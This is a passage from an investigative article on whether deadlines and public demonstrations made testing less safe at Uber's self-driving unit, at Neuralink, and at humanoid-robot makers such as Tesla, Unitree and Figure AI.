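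Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They cited safety, writing that emergency actions "have real-world risk" if the safety driver doesn't take over in time and other drivers aren't paying attention. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may startle the driver behind, and if the danger is real, an alert safety driver should already have reacted. A few weeks later the engineers restored more of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

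The engineers had some reason to worry about this. Employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles and stopped, though Uber denied this. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of those followed sudden braking. But the engineers' argument depended on an alert safety driver, and Uber had just removed the person most likely to notice when the driver wasn't paying attention.

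On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, warned Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the safety driver or the software. He also wrote that safety drivers lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs after repeated mistakes, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Sherman (2018) reported in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* that, by Miller's account, a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February. At about the same time, a lead safety driver sent Meyhofer a long list of complaints about the program. Drivers complained most about having to work alone.

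Uber's executives had only five days to act on Miller's email before the crash, so it may be unfair to say they ignored it. They had much longer to respond to the concerns about solo drivers, which employees had raised when Uber switched to them. The company also knew that some drivers were breaking its phone policy, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. It checked for phone use only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a driver.

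### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, outside any crosswalk. One of Uber's modified Volvos hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's own data (lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light):

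| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
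| 1.5 | 43.8 | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect this. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the fault hadn't caused enough trouble for anyone to fix it.

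Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second braking delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car perform extreme maneuvers. The safety driver got no warning when the delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to reduce the speed of the impact.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

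The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of the drugs in her blood. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019). That March, Arizona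 prosecutors had decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

### Did the planned ride contribute?

The employees' accounts and the NTSB's findings agree on most of the engineering. Both describe a car that handled pedestrians badly, emergency braking that Uber had suppressed, and solo safety drivers who had too much to do. They differ on motive. Some employees told Business Insider that the division's leaders were pushing for a smooth ride so that Khosrowshahi would think the car was further along than it was. Others blamed poor communication between teams. The NTSB published its findings a year after these claims had appeared in the press but didn't mention the planned ride. Its investigators found a poor safety culture and left open whether a demonstration had made it worse.

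The best evidence that the ride influenced the braking decision is that the engineers' email came two days after the "bad experience" target. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make for a smoother ride. But engineers may have been discussing false alarms for weeks, and two days is quick for a new target to produce such a change. The reason in the email also matches the one Uber later gave the NTSB, and the engineers wrote it four months before the fatal crash, so they weren't inventing an excuse for it. They could have believed their safety argument and also known that the change would please their managers, and no known document shows how much each mattered.

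How much the braking delay mattered is also uncertain. The car was roughly 70 feet from Herzberg when the software recognized the emergency. The software also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking at once, within that limit, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If it could have instantly applied the hardest braking its software allowed, it would have hit her at about 20 mph, and she would have had a better chance of surviving. If the November change introduced the limit as well as the delay, its effect was greater than that of the delay alone.

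Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, gave broadly similar results. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off the braking, neither related to passenger comfort. They said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

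There is a better case that schedule pressure contributed through the switch to solo safety drivers. The switch came before the "bad experience" target, so the target can't have caused it. But the *New York Times* reported that Uber was taking steps around the time of the switch to launch a taxi service "as quickly as possible", as Matousek notes. Uber's test cars had covered one million miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. Putting one person in each car gave the company more drivers to collect those miles. The NTSB found that removing the second person had taken away a safeguard and made the remaining driver's job harder, and a second person would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show.

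Bonuses may have added to the pressure. Several employees told Business Insider that Uber's self-driving division paid some people bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber said that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended the practice. In its safety report, the company admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers judge a car by the miles it drives without help, safety drivers may hesitate to take over when they should.

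It is therefore reasonable to believe that pressure to show progress made Uber's testing more dangerous, but nobody has shown that Herzberg would have lived if Khosrowshahi had never planned a ride. Employees' claims about their bosses' motives are also harder to check than the claims about Tesla's video. Elluswamy could confirm that Tesla had mapped a route, but confirming why Uber's engineers suppressed hard braking would require knowing what several people were thinking.

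Khosrowshahi canceled his April visit and never took the ride on a public road. Uber said the cancellation was unrelated to the crash. In September 2018, while the cars were still off the road, the division's senior leaders heard in a meeting that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

When Uber resumed road tests on 20 December 2018, it had put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also removed the one-second delay and allowed its own system to brake hard to lessen the force of a collision. It limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, down from a maximum of 45 mph before the crash. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at that speed. In November 2017, engineers had worried about what would happen if the car braked hard for a false alarm, and driving more slowly partly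 addressed that concern. A slow drive around a one-mile loop would not have impressed a chief executive who had recently considered closing the division.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, more than eight years after its video. The service started with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a safety monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic Laws* (2025). Within days the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, was looking into apparent traffic violations by the cars.

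Passengers could see the monitor, so this launch showed more openly than the 2016 video how much human help the cars had. But passengers couldn't learn from a few rides how often monitors had to step in.

Some of the human help is now out of passengers' sight. In July 2026 Tesla sent NHTSA four more crash reports, one of which covered what the filing classed as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. In early September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel. The next day NHTSA said it was in contact with the company and evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*.

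*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays Electrek's count of eight Cybercab crashes in roughly the cars' first two months. The count means little unless we know how many miles the cars drove and who hit whom. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A count that left this out would have made Uber's software look much worse than it was.

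In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blogger writing as Motorhead (2026) used NHTSA's latest crash reports to compare crashes with miles driven, and concluded that robotaxi crashes were growing faster than mileage. This is more useful than a crash count alone, but the author is a harsh critic of Tesla, and a small fleet's crash rate can change a lot from month to month. Tesla says cars using Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software it sells to customers, have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But those cars have a person at the wheel who is supposed to be watching, so the figure doesn't measure how safe a robotaxi would be without one.

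Motorhead also counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports, and argued that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have reached Level 4 automation, at which a car drives itself within a defined area without relying on a person to take over. Whether they do depends on whether the operators steered the cars remotely or only gave advice, such as suggesting a way around a blocked lane.

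A passenger in a car with no steering wheel will naturally assume that no human is driving. To check this, they would have to know how often Tesla's remote operators take control per mile, including on trips without a crash.

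## What did deadlines do to testing at Neuralink?

Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Elon Musk founded in 2016, could not put its device in a person until the FDA had reviewed its animal tests, whereas Tesla could sell Autopilot without asking a regulator first. Musk began announcing dates for human trials in 2019 and missed most of them. Employees have blamed several botched animal experiments on his demands for speed, but they have not publicly traced any of the mistakes to a particular demonstration.

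The implant lets a paralyzed person operate a computer by thinking about moving. It sits in the skull, and a surgical robot sews its 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair, into the brain. Electrodes on the threads pick up nerve cell activity, and software works out which movement the person intends and moves a cursor to match. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device doesn't cure paralysis or restore natural speech.

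An implant's threads can cause inflammation in the brain or rupture blood vessels, and a faulty battery can damage the tissue around it. Developers test implants in animals first, partly because they can examine the brain afterward, which usually means killing the animal. According to Fortune (2022), Neuralink said it had put down two monkeys on planned dates to collect data that only an autopsy could provide.

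### Three showings and a moving date

In 2020 Neuralink presented Gertrude, a pig with an implant in her brain, and in 2021 it released footage of a monkey playing the video game Pong through its implant. *Elon Musk's Neuralink staff claim his demands to rush brain implant trials* (Taylor, 2022) mentions both demonstrations. They supported claims about capability, namely that the device could record signals from a living brain and that software could turn those signals into moves in a game. Neither showed whether the implant's threads would stay in place for years or how often the surgery went wrong.

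Most of the forecasts below come from a list in Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk's bid to test brain chips in humans* (March 2023). The December 2021 forecast comes from Kahn and Vanian's *Neuralink former employees say Elon Musk applies relentless pressure* (2022).

| Date | Forecast or event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Neuralink aims to get approval for human trials by the end of 2020, Musk says |
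| 2020 | Neuralink presents the pig |
| February 2021 | Musk says human trials might begin later that year |
| 2021 | Neuralink releases the monkey footage |
| December 2021 | Musk hopes for the first human implants in 2022 |
| Early 2022 | Neuralink applies to the FDA, which refuses |
| April 2022 | Musk says the company "aspirationally" aims for a human implant that year |
| 30 November 2022 | At a livestreamed "show and tell", Musk expects a human implant in six months |
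| 2023 | The FDA approves a human trial |
| January 2024 | Neuralink's first patient receives an implant |

Neuralink hadn't applied to the FDA when the first two target dates passed, so the agency can't have caused those delays. The last forecast was the closest, but it predicted an implant in six months and the implant took about fourteen.

The 2022 event is the best example of Neuralink making safety claims at a public showing. Musk said he considered the device safe enough for his own children. Asked about the danger of replacing an implant with a newer one, an engineer, Alex Wood-Thomas, said that scarring in the brain was so slight that the threads were "actually removed quite easily". Several employees thought this was misleading and unsupported by the animal studies, according to two people at the company and internal discussions that Reuters saw. Wood-Thomas may have overstated the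 point unintentionally while answering live, but the FDA had already told Neuralink that it doubted whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging the brain.

The audience didn't hear that the FDA had refused the trial. Musk said that Neuralink had submitted "most of our paperwork", and officials described the agency's safety questions as part of a continuing conversation. As a private company, Neuralink had no duty to disclose the refusal, but viewers would have thought the device was much closer to approval than it was.

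### Experiments that staff had to repeat

A few days after the event, Reuters published an investigation based on dozens of company documents and interviews with more than 20 current and former employees (a version ran in The Korea Times as *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests*). Reuters identified four experiments, involving 86 pigs and two monkeys, in which human errors had weakened the results. Three of the employees said Neuralink had to repeat the tests and kill more animals, and they blamed poor preparation by staff working under intense pressure.

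In one case staff implanted wrong-sized devices in 25 pigs, and the company repeated the test with 36 sheep, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink under federal investigation for animal testing practices*. Popular Science also mentions that staff used the wrong surgical glue in monkeys and placed implants on the wrong vertebrae in pigs.

By these accounts, Neuralink staff rushing to meet deadlines ran the tests but made mistakes that left some of the results nearly useless. A pig's reaction to an implant of the wrong size is poor evidence about one of the right size. The hurry may not have made the work faster, since checking the devices for an extra day would have taken far less time than a second experiment. Three employees told Reuters that the errors had raised doubts inside the company about the quality of its data, which it needed to win approval for a human trial.

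In 2022, one employee wrote an angry message to colleagues about the need to prevent "hack jobs" in animal surgery. The employee complained that rushed schedules left staff unprepared and overstressed, and that staff made last-minute changes before operations to meet deadlines.

Five people who worked on the animal experiments said they had asked for a more traditional approach, in which researchers test one element at a time and draw conclusions before starting the next study. Neuralink instead started new tests before it had fixed the problems in earlier ones. If a team changes both the thread and the surgical method between two studies and the inflammation disappears, it can't tell which change helped. Overlapping studies can make sense when each one takes months, but they use more animals and make the results harder to interpret. Kahn and Vanian describe a similar problem in engineering,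 where staff sometimes had to settle questions such as electrode design before the relevant animal data arrived.

Reuters did not report how many experiments Neuralink had run, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its story or compare the company with other device makers. Its estimate that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018 does not measure errors either, because researchers routinely kill laboratory animals at the end of a study, and most of these deaths may have had nothing to do with haste. The headline on Taylor's article attributes all 1,500 deaths to Musk's demands, but the employees told Reuters only that the number was higher than it needed to be.

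### A particular event or constant pressure?

The evidence of general pressure to work faster is strong. On 8 February 2022 Musk sent staff a news article about Swiss researchers whose implant had helped a paralyzed man walk. Ten minutes later he wrote, "we are simply not moving fast enough. It is driving me nuts!" Three people told Reuters that he had repeatedly asked employees to imagine they had bombs strapped to their heads. A former employee who had asked for slower, more careful testing recalled a senior executive replying that Musk's demands for speed made that impossible. Kahn and Vanian had heard similar accounts from half a dozen former employees earlier in the year, though they noted that such tensions are common at start-ups working on new technology.

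There is little evidence that Neuralink's public demonstrations caused errors. In the published accounts, employees described rushed surgeries but didn't say that anyone hurried an operation for the pig demonstration, the monkey video or the 2022 event. At Uber, by contrast, employees linked changes in the self-driving car to a planned ride for the chief executive.

The start date for human trials mattered more. In one undated document Neuralink hoped for permission to test ten people by December 2021, and in another, from late 2022, it expected permission by 7 March 2023. Three employees told Reuters that leaders wanted to speed up animal experiments to answer the FDA's concerns. The FDA's refusal therefore forced Neuralink to gather more evidence but also gave it a reason to rush the work.

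Musk could miss these dates with little obvious harm to himself, and Neuralink's private valuation still passed $1 billion. His employees had more to fear. One person recalled a meeting in late 2020 or early 2021 at which Musk shouted until about 2 a.m. about slow progress with regulators and threatened major changes. Several weeks later he fired the company's president, Max Hodak. The reason for the firing isn't public, but a junior surgeon or engineer who saw these events would probably have treated the next date as fixed, even if Musk was willing to move it.

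### The company's answer and the inspections

Neuralink did not respond to Reuters' questions about the December 2022 story. In February 2022, it had denied an accusation by the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that opposes animal experiments, that it had caused monkeys extreme suffering at the University of California, Davis. It said it had put down eight animals there, six of them on veterinary advice, and that four of the six had infections related to the implant. UC Davis said its staff had monitored the animals around the clock and reported incidents to the committee that oversees its animal research, which required new training and procedures where necessary.

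In September 2023 Musk wrote that no monkey had died as a result of a Neuralink implant, and that the company had chosen monkeys already close to death for its early tests. According to Fortune (2023), the Physicians Committee says university records show 12 deaths after implantation. Musk's statement is hard to reconcile even with Neuralink's account of the infections, unless he meant to exclude animals that vets put down.

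People on both sides of the dispute have praised the animals' living conditions. Neuralink describes a 6,000-square-foot animal facility it opened in 2020 and a monthly award for staff who stand up for animals. Some of Reuters' sources praised the housing, and Popular Science repeats a comparison to a "Monkey Disneyland". Good housing is compatible with careless surgery, so the praise doesn't settle whether the company rushed its experiments.

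The US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, inspected both of Neuralink's facilities in January 2023 after a complaint from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine. In a letter to Congress that July, Agriculture Secretary Thomas Vilsack wrote that inspectors had found no violations beyond a 2019 incident that the company had already reported, according to Reuters. In that incident, a surgeon closed holes in a monkey's skull with a sealant that the oversight committee had not approved. The department did not cite Neuralink because its policy at the time exempted laboratories that reported their own violations, according to *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm*. The department dropped that policy in 2021. The Physicians Committee complained that Vilsack had not addressed another incident, from September 2018.

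The inspectors' findings are consistent with what the employees said. American rules set no limit on how many animals a company may use and give scientists wide discretion over how to use them. A company that had to repeat an experiment because it fitted the wrong device would not necessarily have broken the law.

The department's inspector general had opened a separate investigation in 2022, at a federal prosecutor's request. Levy (2025) reported that it was still open in January 2025, when security agents escorted the inspector general, Phyllis Fong, from her office. The Trump administration had fired Fong and 16 other government watchdogs, so her removal alone doesn't show that Neuralink was the reason. Her office has apparently never published the results of the investigation.

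### The FDA's refusal and approval

Seven current and former employees told Reuters about the FDA's refusal, and four of them had read the agency's confidential letter. The FDA listed dozens of problems, some of them minor. Its main concerns were these:

- The lithium battery might fail. The agency wanted animal studies showing that this was very unlikely, because a fault could send current into brain tissue.
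- The threads might migrate to other parts of the brain.
- Surgeons might not be able to remove the device without damaging the brain.
- The device might overheat.

A refusal at this stage is fairly common. The FDA says it approves about two-thirds of applications for human trials of devices on the first attempt, and 85% after a second review. It must respond within 30 days, but it can meet that deadline by sending a list of questions.

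Neuralink implanted devices in dozens more pigs to study whether the threads moved. Two people told Reuters that the FDA had suggested starting with fewer patients and adding others months later. The suggestion disappointed Neuralink because it could delay final approval, though it would also have exposed fewer people to any early problem. The FDA approved a human trial in 2023. If the agency had been unable to refuse, the company might have operated on its first patient before doing the additional pig studies.

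Some pigs developed granulomas, a type of inflammation that can form around a foreign object or an infection. One ran a fever and heaved after surgery, but researchers didn't realize how severe its condition was until they examined its brain after death. Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink has faced issues with its tiny wires for years* (2024) describes a months-long internal investigation. Neuralink never found the cause, but one source said it had concluded that the implant and its threads were not to blame. Neuralink may have been able to rule them out without finding another cause, but it hasn't published the evidence that would let outsiders check.

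The FDA also inspected Neuralink's animal laboratory and cited it for problems with record-keeping. It asked the company to make voluntary corrections and said it had found no violations that would undermine the device's safety, according to Silicon UK's *Musk's Neuralink Animal Lab Cited For 'Objectionable Conditions'*. Reviewers rely on a company's records to judge experiments they didn't watch, so poor records can make those judgments less reliable.

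### Loose threads and the human trials

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the shoulders down in a diving accident. In the weeks after his operation in January 2024, some of the implant's 64 threads pulled out of his brain, so fewer electrodes could read its signals. Neuralink disclosed this in May but didn't say how many threads had pulled out. It changed its software to make better use of the remaining signals, and said this had restored the implant's performance. Neuralink didn't mention any harm to Arbaugh's health in its announcement, and he could still play games and browse the internet.

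Five people told Reuters that Neuralink had known for years that the threads might retract. Three of them said that animal tests before the FDA's approval had shown this risk, and that the company had judged it too low to justify a redesign. One source said Neuralink had given the FDA these results. If so, the FDA knew about the risk when it allowed a small trial, and neither it nor the company had missed the problem through hurried testing.

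Neuralink also had a sound engineering reason not to change the threads. It wanted surgeons to be able to pull them out easily when replacing an implant. Firmer anchoring might have kept the threads in place, but it could also have damaged the brain if they came loose or if surgeons had to remove the device. Whether Neuralink struck the right balance is a matter of judgment. A fixed date could have influenced that judgment because a redesign would have taken time, but the sources don't claim that it did.

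Arbaugh's trial is an early feasibility study with a planned enrollment of 15, according to DecenTrialz's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE*. Its main measures are complications from the device and the surgery within twelve months. Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, lists June 2026 as the expected date of the last twelve-month check and January 2031 as the expected end of the study. Neuralink also has trials elsewhere, including one in Britain for up to seven people.

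Most of the public reports are about what patients can do. University of Miami's *Paralyzed Veteran Surgically Implanted with Neuralink Device* describes a man who received an implant in April 2025 and uses it to control his computer and phone. The first British patient moved a cursor within hours of surgery, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. These abilities benefit people who can't use their hands, and they are much better evidence of what the implant can do than the monkey video.

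By October 2025 Neuralink had sent the *New England Journal of Medicine* a paper on its first three patients, including safety data, PYMNTS (2025) reported, citing Bloomberg. The paper would be the company's first peer-reviewed publication on its human results, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*. On 1 December 2026 The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the company, wrote that the paper had not appeared.

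In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved LINK, a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device. The company said that more than 30 people had taken part in its research. If 30 people had received implants and none had suffered a serious complication, the 95% upper bound on the complication rate would still be about 9.5%, and that bound would cover only the time they had lived with the device. The FDA presumably has fuller safety data than the public does.

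Other brain implants have similar gaps in their safety records. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that studies were small, some counted the same patients, and long-term follow-up was incomplete. The review warns against treating any type of implanted brain-computer interface as generally safe. LINK could fill some of these gaps for Neuralink's device, but the company's announcement didn't give the number of participants or the study's length.

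## What do humanoid robot demonstrations leave out?

Neuralink had to get its tests past a regulator, but a company can show a humanoid robot to the public and take deposits for it without doing so first. Most people therefore judge these machines from videos and stage shows, which rarely reveal what would have happened if someone had been standing next to the robot.

### Six questions about a robot video

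- **Who is controlling it?** A person may be steering from another room, or the robot may be repeating rehearsed movements. Neither tells a viewer what its software would decide to do by itself.
- **How many takes did the team film?** The published clip may be the best of many.
- **How fast is the playback?** Slow, hesitant work looks skilled at ten times normal speed.
- **How familiar is the setting?** A robot that has practiced in one kitchen for months may struggle in the kitchen next door.
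- **How often does it fail, and how badly?** Dropping a towel and falling on a child are both failures, and a single success rate hides the difference.
- **How close are people?** If nobody is within reach, the video contains no evidence about how the robot behaves around them.

### Optimus and Neo

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots moved among guests and served drinks. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla employees had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, although the robots could walk without help. In one guest's video, a robot bartender says that a human is assisting it.

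The guests stood within arm's reach of the robots, closer than people get in most robot videos. But if operators were guiding the robots, the safe evening is evidence only about robots with operators. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a robotics newsletter, reports that Tesla has started making its first production-quality Optimus units and that Musk wants 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, though he concedes that the AI isn't finished.

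The robotics company 1X was more open about human help when it launched its $20,000 home robot, Neo, in October 2025. It told buyers that its staff could operate Neo remotely for chores the robot hadn't learned. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist who tried Neo before the launch reported that an operator had controlled it throughout. Buyers couldn't tell from 1X's disclosure how many chores Neo would manage alone, or how safely.

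A remote operator can make a robot safer, for example by noticing a toddler that the software has missed. But operators depend on a connection that can fail. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early safety controller that sat outside the company's humanoid robot, Digit. Digit fell over if communication with the controller broke down.

### The H2-X loses part of a leg

On 21 October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video of its new humanoid, the H2-X. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) describes the robot shielding a person from an attack and lifting the front of a car. The robot also kicked in a car door and did a flip off a platform about four meters high. Unitree said it intended the robot for security and emergency rescue.

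The next day, an H2-X fell while attempting a side flip in front of an audience in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). 凤凰网's *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿，前一天刚演示踢凹车门* (2026) adds that the lower leg came off at the joint and that Unitree had just been promoting the robot's resistance to falls and impacts.

The video of Unitree's H2-X does not answer the basic question of how the robot was controlled. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) notes that the moves could have been autonomous, teleoperated or pre-programmed. Unitree had also not published a price or specification sheet, so buyers had little to check the footage against.

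Media coverage soon dropped some of the qualifications that Unitree did give. Global Times reported that the robot could operate for up to eight hours, compared with three for the standard H2, but the video's caption gives the eight hours as standing time, which uses much less power than fighting off an intruder. Xinhua's *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026), a social media post from China's state news agency, said that the H2-X "takes a 4-meter drop in stride". The post didn't mention how many drops Unitree had filmed or what condition the robot was in afterward.

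The live fall was more informative than the video, but people can read too much into it too. Clips of robots failing spread because they are funny or alarming. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes another Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. People rarely share uneventful practice runs, so failure clips can make robots look worse than they are, the opposite effect of a company showing only its best takes.

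The cause of the H2-X's fall also matters. A joint worn out by days of rehearsal would be a maintenance problem, but one that breaks in any bad landing would be a serious design fault in a rescue robot. Unitree had not commented publicly by 25 October and did not reply to Global Times.

### Does everyone know it's a prototype?

Some users of the Chinese social network Weibo defended Unitree, arguing that glitches are a natural part of technical progress. Even some critics accepted that the H2-X was not yet mass-produced. This defense of the fall is fair, because Unitree wasn't selling the robot, and at the same conference its founder, Wang Xingxing, spoke about the difficulty of moving robots from demonstrations to real work. A company that attempts a flip live also takes a risk it could avoid by showing only edited video. If the public punished every stumble, companies would have even more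 reason to stick to video.

The defense is weaker for the launch video, which showed a robot protecting people from a knife or a car without making clear how much of that the robot could do unaided. It is weaker still when a company takes customers' money. The New York start-up Tuesday Labs is accepting $200 refundable deposits for Voxel, a home robot that Newsroom America says still needs a major hardware redesign. Tuesday Labs does tell buyers that deliveries won't start before 2028 and that the price may change.

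Investors also watch these demonstrations. The Star's *China's robots know kung fu and can scale walls* (2026) reported in August that Unitree hoped to raise about $900 million by selling shares. On 23 October, the day after the fall, its shares rose 20%. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may sensibly have decided that one broken leg was weak evidence about future sales. Still, the rise gave the company no reason to regret showing the robot early.

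Public failures mostly show robots falling or breaking on a stage, where organizers can keep spectators back. They leave out laboratory incidents that endanger employees. A former safety engineer alleges that a robot in a Figure AI laboratory swung at a refrigerator and nearly hit an employee.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, an American start-up that first built humanoid robots for factories, sped up its plans to put them in homes in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that its work for BMW was more modest than its videos and comments suggested. At about the same time, Figure promised to provide some of the information that robot videos leave out. heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that the company planned to test how well its robots kept their balance and recognized people and animals, and to publish quarterly safety reports that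 would list failures.

Robert Gruendel, the engineer who announced the center, sued Figure that November. He had been the company's head of product safety, and he claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a detailed account of the complaint, lists Gruendel's allegations. He says that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

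A robot that can exert high force can still be acceptably safe if something reliably keeps that force away from people. Ordinary industrial arms can kill a person, so factories put them behind fences. The complaint alleges that Figure's protections were poor. Gruendel says employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training, and that the robots couldn't reliably sense when people were near. He also says Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

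Two of the allegations concern what Figure showed investors. Gruendel claims that its leaders blocked several safety measures because they would have made the robot look less impressive. If so, Figure sacrificed safety for its demonstrations. He also says the company showed investors a rigorous safety plan during fundraising, then quietly weakened it after the round closed. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that two potential investors saw the plan and that the round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. Companies can have good reasons to revise a plan, so the strength of this claim depends on what Figure cut and whether it told the investors.

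A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that when he was fired on 2 September 2025, the company cited a "change in business direction", and that he had received a raise and a positive review only weeks earlier. If he is right about the review, it weakens the company's explanation for firing him, but it isn't evidence of how hard the robot could hit. Figure could also point to a LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised its "safety-forward approach", although his main example was the battery.

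The case may never establish how dangerous the robots were. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that Gruendel relies on California laws that protect employees who report what they reasonably believe to be violations. One of them presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer shows otherwise. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robots were unsafe, and Figure could win by showing that it fired him for another reason. The impact-test data and the dated versions of the safety plan would be much better evidence of the robots' danger than the verdict.

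Gruendel also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Without one, the company could not have compiled a reliable list of failures for its quarterly reports.

### Why a good flip is no evidence of safety

A robot can perform a rehearsed flip without detecting any people. It has to track the floor and its own limbs, while a person can keep the stage clear. In a home, it would have to detect a child running up behind it and limit its force if they collided. The strong, fast motors needed for a flip also make a collision worse.

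Stopping a humanoid robot safely is also harder than it looks. Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. The standard H2 is 1.8 meters tall and weighs 70 kilograms. If a robot that size toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 16 mph, and it could land on anyone within about two meters. Agility Robotics eventually gave Digit a separate safety computer that can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the robot powered until it has come to a controlled halt.

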